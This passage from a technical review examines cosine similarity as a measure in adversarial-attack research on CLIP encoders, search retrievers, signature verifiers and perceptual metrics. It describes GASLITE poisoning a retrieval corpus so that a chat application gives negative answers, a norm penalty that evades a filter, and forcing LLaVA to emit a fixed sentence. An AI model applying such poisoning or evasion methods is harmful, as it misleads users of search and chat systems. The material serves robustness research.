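margin / ‖t₁ − t₂‖.

If the two texts have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, ‖t₁ − t₂‖ is √(2 − 2 × 0.8), or about 0.63.

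| True class | Rival | Margin | Smallest turn that changes the class | Cosine with the original embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 1.8° | 0.9995 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.4° | 0.949 |

A turn of 5 degrees in the best direction, which gives a cosine of 0.996 with the original, changes the class in the first case but not in the second. Anyone who knows the margin can therefore use the cosine between the original and perturbed embeddings to guarantee that some changes of class are impossible. In the second case, no perturbation with a cosine above 0.949 can change the class to this rival.

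### The same encoder with different reference texts

Cosine similarity is also adequate only if the attack targets the same cosine that the system uses. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered images from six animal classes to lower their cosine similarity with the standard text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. The attack lowered this similarity for every image.

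They then scored the same images in two other ways. One, CuPL, compares the image with a language model's descriptions of the class, for instance that a platypus resembles a beaver with a duck's bill. Its score fell for only 64.8% of the altered images. The other, WCA, compares parts of the image with such descriptions, and its score fell for 28.6%. Some altered images scored higher than their originals.

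CuPL uses the same image embedding as the standard score, so the different result comes entirely from the texts. An attack can turn an embedding away from one description of a platypus and towards another. These percentages aren't attack success rates, because the correct class's score can fall without another class scoring higher.

The researchers concluded that defences should train against attacks on several descriptions at once. Their method creates training attacks by lowering the average cosine similarity with five descriptions. On 15 datasets that the encoder hadn't seen in fine-tuning, robust accuracy averaged 35.4%, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method. Under AutoAttack, a stronger collection of attacks, the figures were 30.1% and 28.9%, so using more descriptions helped, but perhaps by less than the first comparison suggests.

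### Planted passages in search engines

In a search engine, the attacker's passage has to score higher than other passages. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024), in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, tested this with an attack called GASLITE. To get people to see a particular message, the attacker adds passages containing it to the search engine's collection. GASLITE appends a string of words, often nonsensical, to the message and optimises the string to bring the passage's embedding close to those of the targeted queries. The attacker knows the encoder's weights but can't read the rest of the collection.

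The researchers tested nine encoders on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. They measured success by appeared@10, the share of queries for which at least one planted passage is among the first ten results. The table shows results for two encoders that rank by cosine, averaged over 50 queries that the attacker knew and targeted one at a time.

| Encoder | Planted passage | Average cosine with the query | Appeared@10 |
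|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Message only | 0.685 | 0% |
| E5 | Message and repeated query | 0.881 | 59% |
| E5 | GASLITE | 0.971 | 100% |
| MiniLM | Message only | 0.016 | 0% |
| MiniLM | Message and repeated query | 0.618 | 33% |
| MiniLM | GASLITE | 0.974 | 100% |

Planted passages reached the first ten results for a third of the queries with MiniLM, but never with E5, even though their average cosine was lower with MiniLM (0.618) than with E5 (0.685). E5 gives even unrelated texts high scores, so a planted passage needs a higher cosine to rank among the first ten.

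GASLITE's passage came first for all of these queries with all nine encoders. This is the easiest setting because the attacker knows the exact query. In a more realistic test, the attacker targeted a topic such as Harry Potter and knew half of the queries about it. With six of the nine encoders, at least one of ten planted passages reached the top ten results for more than half of the remaining queries, averaged over eight topics. Targeting queries on every subject was much harder. With 100 planted passages, that share was between 5% and 20% for most encoders.

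Newer and larger encoders were also vulnerable. The GASLITE attack reached the top ten results for every known query against Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, GTE-ModernBERT and Stella, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Stella was slightly more robust than the other two when the attack targeted topics.

A high rank may be only a step towards the attacker's goal. Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested a chat application that gives a language model three retrieved passages to use in its answer. They inserted ten passages disparaging Harry Potter into the text of the seven novels and asked 20 questions about him. The application retrieved a planted passage for 65% of the questions, but only 35% of the answers turned negative. Measuring success by rank would therefore have overstated the effect on the answers, even though rank is closer to the outcome than cosine similarity is.

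### Norms and geometry in the search tests

Encoders that rank by dot product were more vulnerable than those that rank by cosine. An attacker can raise a dot product by lengthening the passage's embedding as well as by turning it towards the query's, and the score has no upper limit. With Contriever, a dot-product encoder, GASLITE's passages for a known query had an average dot product of 3.45 with it, compared with 1.41 for passages that repeated the query.

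The adversarial passages for dot-product encoders had unusually large norms, and the attack worked better on encoders where the norms grew more. This suggests a simple defence of removing every passage whose norm exceeds the largest norm of an ordinary passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif tried this on Contriever-MS, a version of Contriever further trained on MS MARCO, and the filter caught GASLITE's passages.

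They then added a penalty on large norms to the attack. After filtering, the new passages reached the top ten results for 9.6% of queries about a topic. Without a filter, a single ordinary GASLITE passage had reached the top ten for all such queries. Most of the attack's success on this encoder therefore seems to have depended on large norms, although a better-tuned version might evade the filter more often.

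This mechanism explains why dot products can make an attack easier, but the nine encoders differ in other ways. The original Contriever had no training on MS MARCO, and passages that just repeated a query reached its first ten results 96% of the time, compared with 59% for Contriever-MS. Its extreme vulnerability may be partly due to unfamiliar queries. Norms also grew much less with one of the other dot-product encoders, and the researchers leave the reason open. A controlled test would be to train the same encoder with each scoring function and attack both versions.

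E5 and MiniLM both rank by cosine, so norms can't explain why E5 was consistently easier to attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif point to anisotropy, since random pairs of texts have high cosine similarities in E5 and low ones in MiniLM. Across the handful of encoders they tested, stronger anisotropy correlated with greater vulnerability, but they leave the question of cause to later work.

They suggest this happens because a single passage can be close to many queries if the queries lie close together. GASLITE moves a passage's embedding toward the average of the query embeddings. If many queries have a typical pairwise cosine of c, their average has a cosine of about √c with each, which is 0.89 for c = 0.8 and 0.55 for c = 0.3.

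But ordinary passages also score higher in an anisotropic space, so a higher cosine doesn't by itself give the planted passage a higher rank. The explanation would need evidence that the planted passage's score rises more than theirs.

### Attacks on pairs of images

Verifiers use a fixed threshold instead of a ranking. In *Beyond Decision Boundaries*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked a verifier that judges whether the same person made two marks on ballot papers. Their attack tries to lower the cosine similarity of matching pairs and raise it for non-matching pairs. They describe this as an attack on the relations between embeddings rather than on the class of a single image.

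A neural network, the generator, produced the perturbations. It learned from 1,578 image pairs with full access to the verifier's weights. After training, it needed no further access and altered each image in a single step. It received each image without the other image of the pair and could change each pixel value by at most 16/255 of its range.

The verifier divides the cosine by 0.07 and converts the result to a probability. It accepts a pair if the probability exceeds 0.9962, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.39. The table shows the reported average scores converted back to cosines.

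| Attack | Accuracy | Average cosine, matching pairs | Average cosine, non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| Repeated queries to the verifier (ZO/NES) | 91.9% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| Transfer from a substitute model | 73.6% | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-based (Diff-PGD) | 66.0% | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Generator | 38.6% | −0.17 | 0.23 |

Only the generator gave non-matching pairs a higher average cosine than matching ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call this a complete reversal. The averages did reverse, but if the verifier's decisions had all reversed, its accuracy would have been close to zero.

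The threshold explains the difference. After the attack, the average non-matching pair had a cosine of 0.23, much higher than before but still below the threshold of 0.39, so the verifier would correctly reject such a pair. About half of the pairs match, so a verifier that rejected everything would be 50% accurate. An accuracy of 38.6% therefore means that the verifier accepted at least 23% of the non-matching pairs, but possibly not many more.

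The distinction matters because accepting false pairs lets an impostor through, which is worse than the nuisance of rejecting genuine ones. The attack reduced accuracy to 50.0% and 50.1% on two signature verifiers, SigNet and a DenseNet model. A verifier that gave the same answer to every pair would score about 50%, so the attack may have achieved only one of its two aims on these models. On a third verifier, SigScatNet, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 32.4%.

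The generator also altered both images in every pair, which many real attackers can't do. To get an average matching pair rejected, the attack has to increase the angle between the embeddings from 46 degrees (a cosine of 0.70) to 67 degrees (0.39). An attacker who controls one image has to turn its embedding by at least 21 degrees, which lowers its cosine with the original to 0.93 or less. An attacker who controls both may only need to turn each embedding by about 11 degrees, which keeps each one's cosine with its original at 0.98. A face verifier usually compares a new photograph with a stored one that the attacker can't alter, so the results for ballot marks and signatures may not carry over to face verification.

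The weak result of the gradient-based attack is also surprising, because an attack that optimises each pair separately, with access to the gradients, can usually do at least as well as a generator that has to work for all images. The baseline may have been poorly suited to this task, so the comparison is weak evidence that earlier methods can't reverse the order. A simple defence, randomly transforming the images before verification, raised accuracy under attack only from 36.3% to 48.0% in a separate run.

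### The gradient of cosine similarity

An attack that uses cosine as its target usually follows the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. Let φ be the angle between an embedding e and a fixed vector t. Lengthening or shortening e doesn't change the cosine. Moving e sideways by a small distance s turns it by about s/‖e‖ radians, and cos φ changes at a rate of sin φ per radian. The gradient is therefore at right angles to e and has size

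sin φ / ‖e‖.

Differentiating the cosine formula gives the same result. If ê and t̂ are the unit vectors along e and t, the gradient is (t̂ − cos φ ê)/‖e‖. The vector in brackets has squared norm 1 − 2cos²φ + cos²φ = sin²φ.

For e = (3, 4) and t = (4, 3), cos φ is 0.96 and sin φ is 0.28, so the gradient has size 0.28/5 = 0.056. Doubling e to (6, 8) leaves the angle unchanged and halves the gradient to 0.028.

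The gradient of cosine similarity is zero when the angle φ between two embeddings is zero. Any attack designed to lower the cosine between a perturbed embedding and its original starts with the two identical, so the gradient gives no direction for the first step. A small random change at the start solves the problem.

The attack by Luo and colleagues avoids it differently. The attack starts from the unaltered image, where the cosine with the original has zero gradient, so the first step comes entirely from the part of the loss that pulls the embedding towards a dissimilar image.

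Squared Euclidean distance has the same flaw, since its gradient is also zero at the original embedding, so the flaw is no reason to prefer it. Cosine can also be a very effective target. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues' attack needed pixel changes with an average norm of only 0.29, compared with 0.39 for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which explicitly searches for small changes and had almost the same success rate.

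### Why large norms slow training

The norm in the denominator matters more for training an encoder. Suppose gradient descent with learning rate γ tries to raise the cosine between two embeddings of norm ρ. The gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/ρ, and a step of a given size also turns a longer embedding less. Draganov and colleagues, whose work on norms as a sign of certainty also covers optimisation, prove that the cosine rises by less than

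2γ sin²φ / ρ²

in one step. Doubling the norms cuts this limit to a quarter. Training on cosine also tends to lengthen the embeddings, so it slows itself down.

The bound implies that progress is also slow when two embeddings point in nearly opposite directions, because sin φ is then close to zero. This hardly matters in practice. *The Hidden Pitfalls of the Cosine Similarity Loss* (Draganov, Vadgama and Bekkers, 2024), an earlier version of the work, found that at most 1% of matching pairs were more than 90 degrees apart by the 16th pass through the training data.

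Large norms had a much stronger effect. The usual way to limit them is weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the network's weights. The earlier paper reports CIFAR-10 results for three image encoders: SimSiam and BYOL, which train only on matching pairs, and SimCLR, which also pushes non-matching images apart. The results are below, with average embedding norms in brackets.

| Weight decay | SimCLR | SimSiam | BYOL |
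|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.3% (16.4) | 47.9% (31.4) | 47.3% (30.1) |
| 0.0005 | 81.3% (0.41) | 73.3% (0.81) | 74.3% (0.70) |
| 0.005 | 54.0% (0.10) | 57.2% (0.47) | 78.0% (0.45) |
| 0.05 | 10.0% (0.0) | 10.0% (0.0) | 10.0% (0.0) |

Moderate weight decay reduced the embedding norms and greatly improved accuracy, especially for SimSiam and BYOL. Too much weight decay made the embeddings collapse to zero, which left accuracy no better than guessing. Weight decay also affects a network in other ways, so these results can't show how much of the improvement came from smaller norms.

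Draganov and colleagues also tried dividing all the weights by a constant before training, which makes the embeddings short from the start. After 500 passes, SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet-100 rose from 62.0% to 67.2% and SimCLR's from 59.4% to 60.9%. The gains were larger when some classes were much more common than others. On an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, SimSiam improved from 47.0% to 61.7%. DINO, an encoder whose loss doesn't use cosine, got worse with the same change, which supports the explanation.

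In their most direct test, they left the embeddings unchanged and multiplied each gradient by the embedding's norm, which cancels the division by ‖e‖, but they also had to change the learning-rate schedule. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 24.3% to 29.1% on an unbalanced version of it. Training failed on ImageNet-100 and for the encoders that use only matching pairs. Large norms slow training on cosine similarity, but correcting the gradient isn't a reliable remedy.

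### Why attacks largely escape the scale effect

None of these experiments included an attack, and there are good reasons not to assume that large norms make attacks harder. PGD, the standard attack on image models, repeatedly updates the perturbation δ by the rule

δ ← δ + α sign(gradient),

where α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether the loss rises or falls with each pixel value. Dividing the gradient by 500 instead of 5 doesn't change any signs, so the attack takes exactly the same step. Two exceptions remain. A gradient of exactly zero has no sign to follow, and a very small gradient may round to zero if the computer stores numbers at low precision.

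The effect can also cancel before the attack applies the sign function. If a developer doubles an encoder's output, every norm doubles but the cosine stays the same for every possible image, so its gradient with respect to the pixels stays the same too. The gradient at the embedding halves, but each change in a pixel now moves the embedding twice as far. Training doesn't benefit from this cancellation because training changes the network's weights, and a step of fixed size changes larger weights proportionally less.

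A researcher who suspects that large norms are hiding a model's weaknesses therefore has to test the model with attacks, for example by rescaling the gradient or raising the numerical precision and checking whether robust accuracy falls.

Weak optimisation can make a model look safe. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to force LLaVA, a language model that uses CLIP to process images, to output an exact sentence. The attack succeeded every time with 10,000 steps but much less often with 500. They also describe attacks at higher numerical precision as stronger. These attacks targeted the model's text output rather than a cosine similarity, so they don't show that norms were the obstacle.

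### Defences that train on cosine or Euclidean distance

The same study compares two ways of making CLIP's image encoder robust. Both fine-tune it on images that an attack perturbs during training.

TeCoA, an earlier method, uses labelled images from ImageNet. It computes the cosine between each perturbed image and the text for every class, and trains the encoder to give the right class the highest score. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues propose, uses no labels. It minimises

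‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²,

where φ₀(x) is the original encoder's embedding of the clean image x, φ is the new encoder, and z is the perturbed image that makes this distance largest.

Schlarmann and colleagues give two reasons to expect problems with TeCoA. It trains on a fixed set of class texts, which can distort the embeddings of everything else. Its loss also depends only on cosines, so fine-tuning could multiply each embedding by a different factor without changing the loss. LLaVA uses unnormalised embeddings, so such changes could harm its performance.

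A small Euclidean distance rules out both kinds of drift. The cosine between an image and any text provably changes by at most twice the distance between the old and new image embeddings, divided by the norm of the longer one. If the longer embedding has norm 10 and the distance is 1, no cosine can change by more than 0.2.

The table compares the original CLIP with encoders trained against pixel changes of up to 2/255 or 4/255. The first three result columns give the average accuracy on 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The last three give LLaVA's average score for captioning images and answering questions about them.

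| Encoder | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 2/255 | Accuracy, 4/255 | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
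| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

FARE preserved much more of the performance on clean images than TeCoA did. Under attack, FARE also did better in LLaVA, but the two methods were close in classification, with TeCoA sometimes ahead. TeCoA was clearly more robust on ImageNet, the source of its labels.

The methods also differ in their use of labels and in what they train the encoder to match, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using cosine rather than Euclidean distance. Changes in norm can't fully explain FARE's lead. CLIP classifies by cosine, so it is unaffected if fine-tuning stretches an embedding, yet FARE still led by 7 points on clean images. That lead must come from changes in direction. FARE's lead on clean images was larger in LLaVA, at 9.5 to 9.8 points, and changes in norm may have contributed. But LLaVA's scores are on a different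 scale, so the difference between the two leads doesn't measure that contribution.

Later work confirms FARE's advantage on clean images but not its robustness. In their 2026 comparison, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP encoder on Tiny-ImageNet against pixel changes of up to 1/255 and tested it on 15 other datasets. FARE averaged 58.7% accuracy on clean images, compared with 43.1% for TeCoA, but only 17.9% under attack, compared with 26.0% for TeCoA. Which defence is more robust evidently depends on the encoder, the training images and the strength of the attack.

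*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) repeats the criticism that TeCoA generalises poorly and harms multimodal models, but it cites Schlarmann and colleagues for this, so it adds no independent evidence. Researchers still use both losses. For example, *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) draws on both in a method that fine-tunes several robust models, aligns their embeddings and combines their weights.

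Further results suggest that preserving the direction of embeddings is enough for classification. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average clean accuracy of 59.5% for FARE on 14 datasets, against 62.0% for the original CLIP. The paper's own method penalises changes to the normalised image embeddings, which helps to preserve CLIP's ability to recognise classes outside the fine-tuning data. This penalty does not constrain the norms of the embeddings, which is harmless for a classifier that uses cosine similarity. However, it would not protect a model such as LLaVA, which receives the unnormalised embeddings, against changes in their length.

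## What should be reported with cosine similarity, or instead of it?

A study should report a separate measure for each thing it claims: attack success rate or robust accuracy for the effect on the model, human judgement for whether meaning is preserved, a stated budget for the size of the perturbation, and cosine similarity for the change in the embedding's direction. It should also report reference cosine values from the same encoder, because the scale of cosine similarity differs between embedding spaces.

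### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim | Measure | Cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack makes the model fail | Attack success rate or robust accuracy | Running strong attacks on the victim model | A weak search makes the model look robust |
| The altered input keeps its meaning | Human judgement | Several raters for each pair | Raters may judge shared words instead of meaning |
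| The change is small | A stated budget and the size actually used | Little | Equal sizes can hide very different changes |
| The embedding turned | Cosine similarity | Almost nothing | It ignores length, and its scale varies between encoders |

Attack success rates depend heavily on how well the attack searches. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, attacked image classifiers under a limit on the sum of absolute changes to an image's colour values, with and without a cap on the change to any single value. The cap only removes options, so a perfect search would never do better with it. But against ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, the APGD attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, which means the uncapped search missed successful perturbations within the same limit on the sum.

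Running the uncapped attack five times instead of once also raised its success rate on another classifier, ResNet-50, from 88.71% to 92.43%. A study should therefore state the number of steps and restarts, and check that a stronger attack doesn't change the result much.

A perturbation budget should be reported with more than one number, because the same total change can be spread out or concentrated. Shirian and colleagues measured the total change in each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that total as its limit. On ResNet-50, the largest change to any single value had a median of 0.016 with the cap and 0.457 without it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

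For embeddings, the ratio of the new norm to the old one is a useful addition to the cosine. If k is this ratio, the relative size of the change is

r = √(1 + k² − 2k cos).

A cosine of 0.95 gives r = 0.4 when k = 1.2 and r = 1.10 when k = 2, so the change can be almost three times as large at the same cosine.

Computing many distance measures doesn't replace testing a defense against the attacks themselves. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2024) computed twelve measures, including an angle between colour values, for twelve attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. They hoped to group similar attacks so that a defender could test only one from each group. Few groups appeared consistently across both classifiers and all the analyses, so the researchers advise against reducing the set of attacks.

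They also trained a model to predict attack success from the twelve measures and reported good estimates, but they scored the predictions by their cosine distance from the actual success rates. Predictions of 45% and 30% for attacks that succeed 90% and 60% of the time would get a perfect score, because cosine distance ignores the factor of two.

### Calibrating a cosine score

Suppose an altered text has a cosine of 0.93 with its original. To interpret this number, a researcher can embed a few thousand pairs of unrelated texts with the same encoder. If their cosines average 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the altered text's cosine is only (0.93 − 0.90)/0.02 = 1.5 standard deviations above the average for unrelated texts. If those cosines are normally distributed, about 7% of unrelated pairs would have a higher cosine.

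The cosine similarity between true paraphrases provides an upper reference point. If it averages 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.01, an altered text that scores 0.93 is four standard deviations below the mean, so its score gives little reason to believe that the text kept its meaning.

Comparing the attack with random changes of equal size shows how much the attacker's search contributed. For an image attack, the researcher adds random noise with the same pixel norm as the perturbation to the original image and embeds the result. If the cosine similarity to the original embedding is 0.99 for the noise and 0.93 for the attack, the noise turned the embedding by 8 degrees and the attack turned it by 22, so the attack found a direction that the encoder amplifies. For a text attack, the researcher replaces the same number of words at random.

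This test is less informative when the attacker adds the perturbation directly to the embedding. In that case, the cosine for random noise can be calculated from r alone. If the attack has a different cosine at the same r, we learn only that its perturbation has a component along the original embedding.

Standard deviations can mislead when scores cluster near 1. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.997 between random pairs of GPT-2 vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Two identical vectors, with a cosine of 1, would be only one standard deviation above that average. In such a space, it is safer to report the percentage of unrelated pairs that score at least as high as the altered text.

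If the original text may be a hub, the average and standard deviation should come from its own cosines with a background set, as in the QB-Norm correction that You describes.

Human ratings can also provide a reference point for cosine scores, provided the study reports how common good matches are. People rated 24.5% of the sentence pairs in Tacheny's test at least 0.8, so gte-base's precision of 29.0% at that threshold was hardly better than picking pairs at random. Training an encoder on cosine, as Steck and colleagues recommend, doesn't remove the need for these reference points.

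### What centring and whitening correct

Whitening centres the embeddings by subtracting their average, then makes the coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026) describes a procedure that factors the covariance matrix C, which records how the coordinates vary together, as UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the main directions of variation, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each. Projecting a centred embedding onto these directions and dividing each resulting coordinate by the standard deviation along its direction gives the whitened embedding.

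Centering and scaling embeddings can substantially change their cosine similarity. Suppose embeddings have two uncorrelated coordinates with averages of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 4 and 0.5, and an attack changes (14, 0.5) to (14, −0.5). The cosine similarity between these vectors is about 0.997. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

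| Treatment | Original | Perturbed | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (14, 0.5) | (14, −0.5) | 0.997 |
| Centring | (4, 0.5) | (4, −0.5) | 0.969 |
| Whitening | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

Whitening magnifies a reversal in the second coordinate that raw cosine almost completely hides. This is useful if the coordinate distinguishes positive from negative reviews, but if the coordinate is noise, whitening makes a trivial change look huge. Whitening also does not account for the victim model's sensitivity, which the Jacobian measures locally.

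Centring brings the average cosine close to zero almost automatically, because the centred embeddings add up to zero. Researchers often cite a fall in the average as evidence that the correction worked. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports averages between 0.001 and 0.040 after whitening in all seven models it covers. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, the median cosine between papers fell from 0.833 to −0.010 after centring, removal of the strongest remaining direction and rescaling. Only a comparison with human ratings or task results can show whether the new scores match meaning better.

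Whitening can also make embeddings less useful. *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening lowered classification accuracy for every model and dataset tested, by as much as 11 points with LLaMA models. For some models, it did improve similarity scores for sentences.

The loss of accuracy is surprising because full whitening is reversible, so a linear classifier could in principle undo it. Accuracy probably drops because whitening gives small, noisy directions as much weight as large ones, which makes it harder to learn a good classifier from limited data. Some versions also permanently lose information by discarding the directions with the least variance to save storage.

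The sample used to estimate the average also matters. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) weights each word by its frequency instead of counting every word in the vocabulary equally. In one test on sentences, this raised the score after whitening from 52.21 to 66.92. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) likens centring to fine-tuning on the target data, because the average is calculated from those data.

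In adversarial work, this dependence on the sample can hide an attack. Suppose a perturbation adds the same vector to every embedding. If a researcher centres the clean and attacked embeddings separately, the shift disappears and the cosine between each clean embedding and its attacked version becomes 1. The researcher should therefore estimate the average and covariance from a separate clean sample and apply the same correction to both versions.

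### Scores that combine angle and length

Since cosine ignores length, an obvious remedy is a score that includes it. You's survey lists several, starting with

α cos(x, y) + (1 − α)(‖x‖ + ‖y‖),

where α is a weight between 0 and 1. This score is unsuitable for perturbations because it rises whenever an embedding gets longer. With α = 0.5 and an original norm of 10, an untouched embedding scores 10.5 against itself. An embedding that an attacker has doubled scores 15.5, and one that the attacker has doubled and reversed scores 14.5. Both count as more similar to the original than the original itself.

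The survey also presents Word Rotator's Distance as the difference between two norms plus a weighted angle:

|‖x‖ − ‖y‖| + λ × angle.

The original definition, in *Word Rotator's Distance* (Yokoi, Takahashi and colleagues, 2020), is different. It compares two sentences, each represented by a set of word vectors. The norm of a word's vector is used as the word's importance, and the word's weight is that norm divided by the sum of the norms in its sentence, so the weights in a sentence add up to 1. Weight is then moved from the words of one sentence to the words of the other, and each amount moved is multiplied by 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two word vectors. The distance is the smallest possible sum of these products.

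Suppose a sentence has two words with perpendicular vectors of norms 3 and 1, giving them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Replacing the lighter word with one of the same norm, perpendicular to both, gives a distance of 0.25, while replacing the heavier word in the same way gives 0.75. The distance is therefore larger when a more important word changes, which is sensible for judging altered texts.

However, it doesn't solve the problem of length for whole-text embeddings. With only one vector on each side, both weights are 1 and the distance is 1 − cos, so doubling an embedding has no effect. Doubling every word vector in a sentence has no effect either, because the weights stay the same. A change of length affects the original distance only when it alters one word's weight relative to the others.

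The formula in You's survey does reflect changes in a single embedding's length, but its ranking of attacks depends on λ. Suppose attack A changes the norm by 2 and the angle by 0.1 radians, while attack B changes only the angle, by 0.5 radians. A scores higher when λ = 1 (2.1 versus 0.5), but B scores higher when λ = 10 (5 versus 3). Reporting the angle and the ratio of norms separately avoids the arbitrary choice of λ.

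Yokoi and colleagues report that their method performs well on sentence similarity datasets, but You's survey mentions no test of any combined score on adversarial perturbations. Such a test would have to show that the score predicts the victim model's errors, or human judgements of meaning, better than angle and norm do separately.

### Learned image distances

For images, researchers often measure visible change with LPIPS or DISTS, two distances that use the internal features of a neural network. To compute LPIPS, one passes both images through the network and compares their normalised features at several layers and at every location. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives a version of the formula that amounts to

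LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ wₗ × average over locations of ‖f̂ₗ(x) − f̂ₗ(y)‖².

Here f̂ₗ is the normalised feature vector at one location in layer l, and wₗ is a weight fitted to human judgements. Identical images score 0, and larger values mean a more visible difference. DISTS also compares network features, and combines their similarity in structure and texture.

If LPIPS normalises every feature vector to length 1, each squared distance equals 2 − 2cos, so the formula above is a weighted sum of cosine distances. LPIPS improves on a single cosine similarity by comparing features at many locations and in several layers, with weights fitted to human judgements. But it still ignores the original length of each feature vector and depends on an encoder.

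Attackers can exploit that encoder. *R-LPIPS* (2023) describes perturbations of at most 0.05 per pixel value that produce large LPIPS distances between images with the same content. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) takes two distorted versions of a reference image and adds an imperceptible perturbation to the one that the metric scores as closer to the reference. This often reverses the ranking given by learned metrics, while human opinion stays the same. DreamSim, a newer distance that combines three encoders, has the same weakness. In *LipSim* (2023), a perturbation of size 0.5 halved DreamSim's agreement with human choices, and one of size 2 reduced it to zero.

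These attacks deliberately targeted the metrics, but an ordinary attack on a classifier might affect the metrics too. LPIPS and DISTS use networks trained on ImageNet, and many victim models are also trained on it, so the metrics may share the victim's weaknesses, as the scoring encoder in a text filter can. If an attack limits LPIPS distance during its search, that distance is no longer independent evidence.

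Metrics designed to resist adversarial perturbations reduce the risk. *R-LPIPS* trains a version of LPIPS on perturbed images, *LipSim* proposes a metric with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations, and *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) computes distances with robust CLIP encoders. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) instead reports nine quality measures, because individual measures can disagree on adversarial images. This is reasonable, but if several of the measures use similar networks, they provide less evidence than nine independent measures would.

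If an attack generates a new image instead of editing an original, no measure of distance from the original shows how distorted the new image is. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), for example, includes a comparison with NatADiff, which generates an image from a class label. For NatADiff, LPIPS and DISTS compare two different pictures of the same class, so a large distance doesn't mean the new picture looks distorted.

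### Comparing attacks on equal terms

Two attacks may have different cosines or LPIPS distances only because one lowers accuracy more. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026) avoids this by adjusting each attack's budget until accuracy falls to one third of its value on clean images.

They used this procedure to compare measures of perturbation size. The ℓp norm raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the pth root, so p = 1 gives the sum of absolute changes and p = 2 gives the Euclidean norm. Across nine classifier architectures and four datasets, values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels substantially and keeping the perturbation smooth. If the budgets had been arbitrary, the differences between values of p could have come from the strength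 of the attacks.

The same method would make cosine scores easier to compare. If two attacks both reduce accuracy from 90% to 30%, and their average cosines are 0.6 and 0.8, the second did equal damage with less rotation. However, the method requires searching for the right budget for every attack, model and dataset. The result also applies only to the chosen level of damage, and a poor search algorithm will need a larger budget to reach that level. Duhme and colleagues saw the algorithm's influence when sparsity and smoothness changed noticeably between p = 1 and p = 1.01, where they had to switch algorithms.

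Two attacks can leave a model with equal accuracy and still fool different images. Suppose attack A fools an easy image with a distortion of 0.10 and a hard one with 0.50, while attack B fools only the easy image, with 0.12. B has the lower average distortion, 0.12 against 0.30, even though A needed less distortion on the only image both fooled.

Shirian and colleagues therefore also compare LPIPS and DISTS on only the images that both versions of an attack fool. For APGD on ResNet-50, a cap of 4/255 lowered the success rate from 89.43% to 85.51% and the median LPIPS distance from 0.0155 to 0.0049. Some of the drop in LPIPS could have come from losing difficult images. But on the images that both versions fooled, the cap still lowered LPIPS by a median of 0.0105, and the result for DISTS was similar.

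This comparison leaves out the images on which only one attack succeeds, which may be the most interesting. It needs to be reported with the success rates, because an attack that succeeds on only three easy images could otherwise look excellent.

### A worked report

The following attack and all its results are invented. The attack replaces up to three words in a film review to change a classifier's label. The researchers run it on 1,000 correctly classified reviews of about 40 words each.

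| What the study reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Budget | At most 3 replaced words and 500 queries per review |
| Attack success rate | 62%, or 66% with five runs |
| Success rate of random replacements | 4% |
| Successful texts that kept their meaning | 50 of 200, judged by five people each |
| Median cosine from the scoring encoder | 0.97 |
| Average cosine of unrelated reviews | 0.90 (standard deviation 0.02) |
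| Average cosine of true paraphrases | 0.95 (standard deviation 0.02) |
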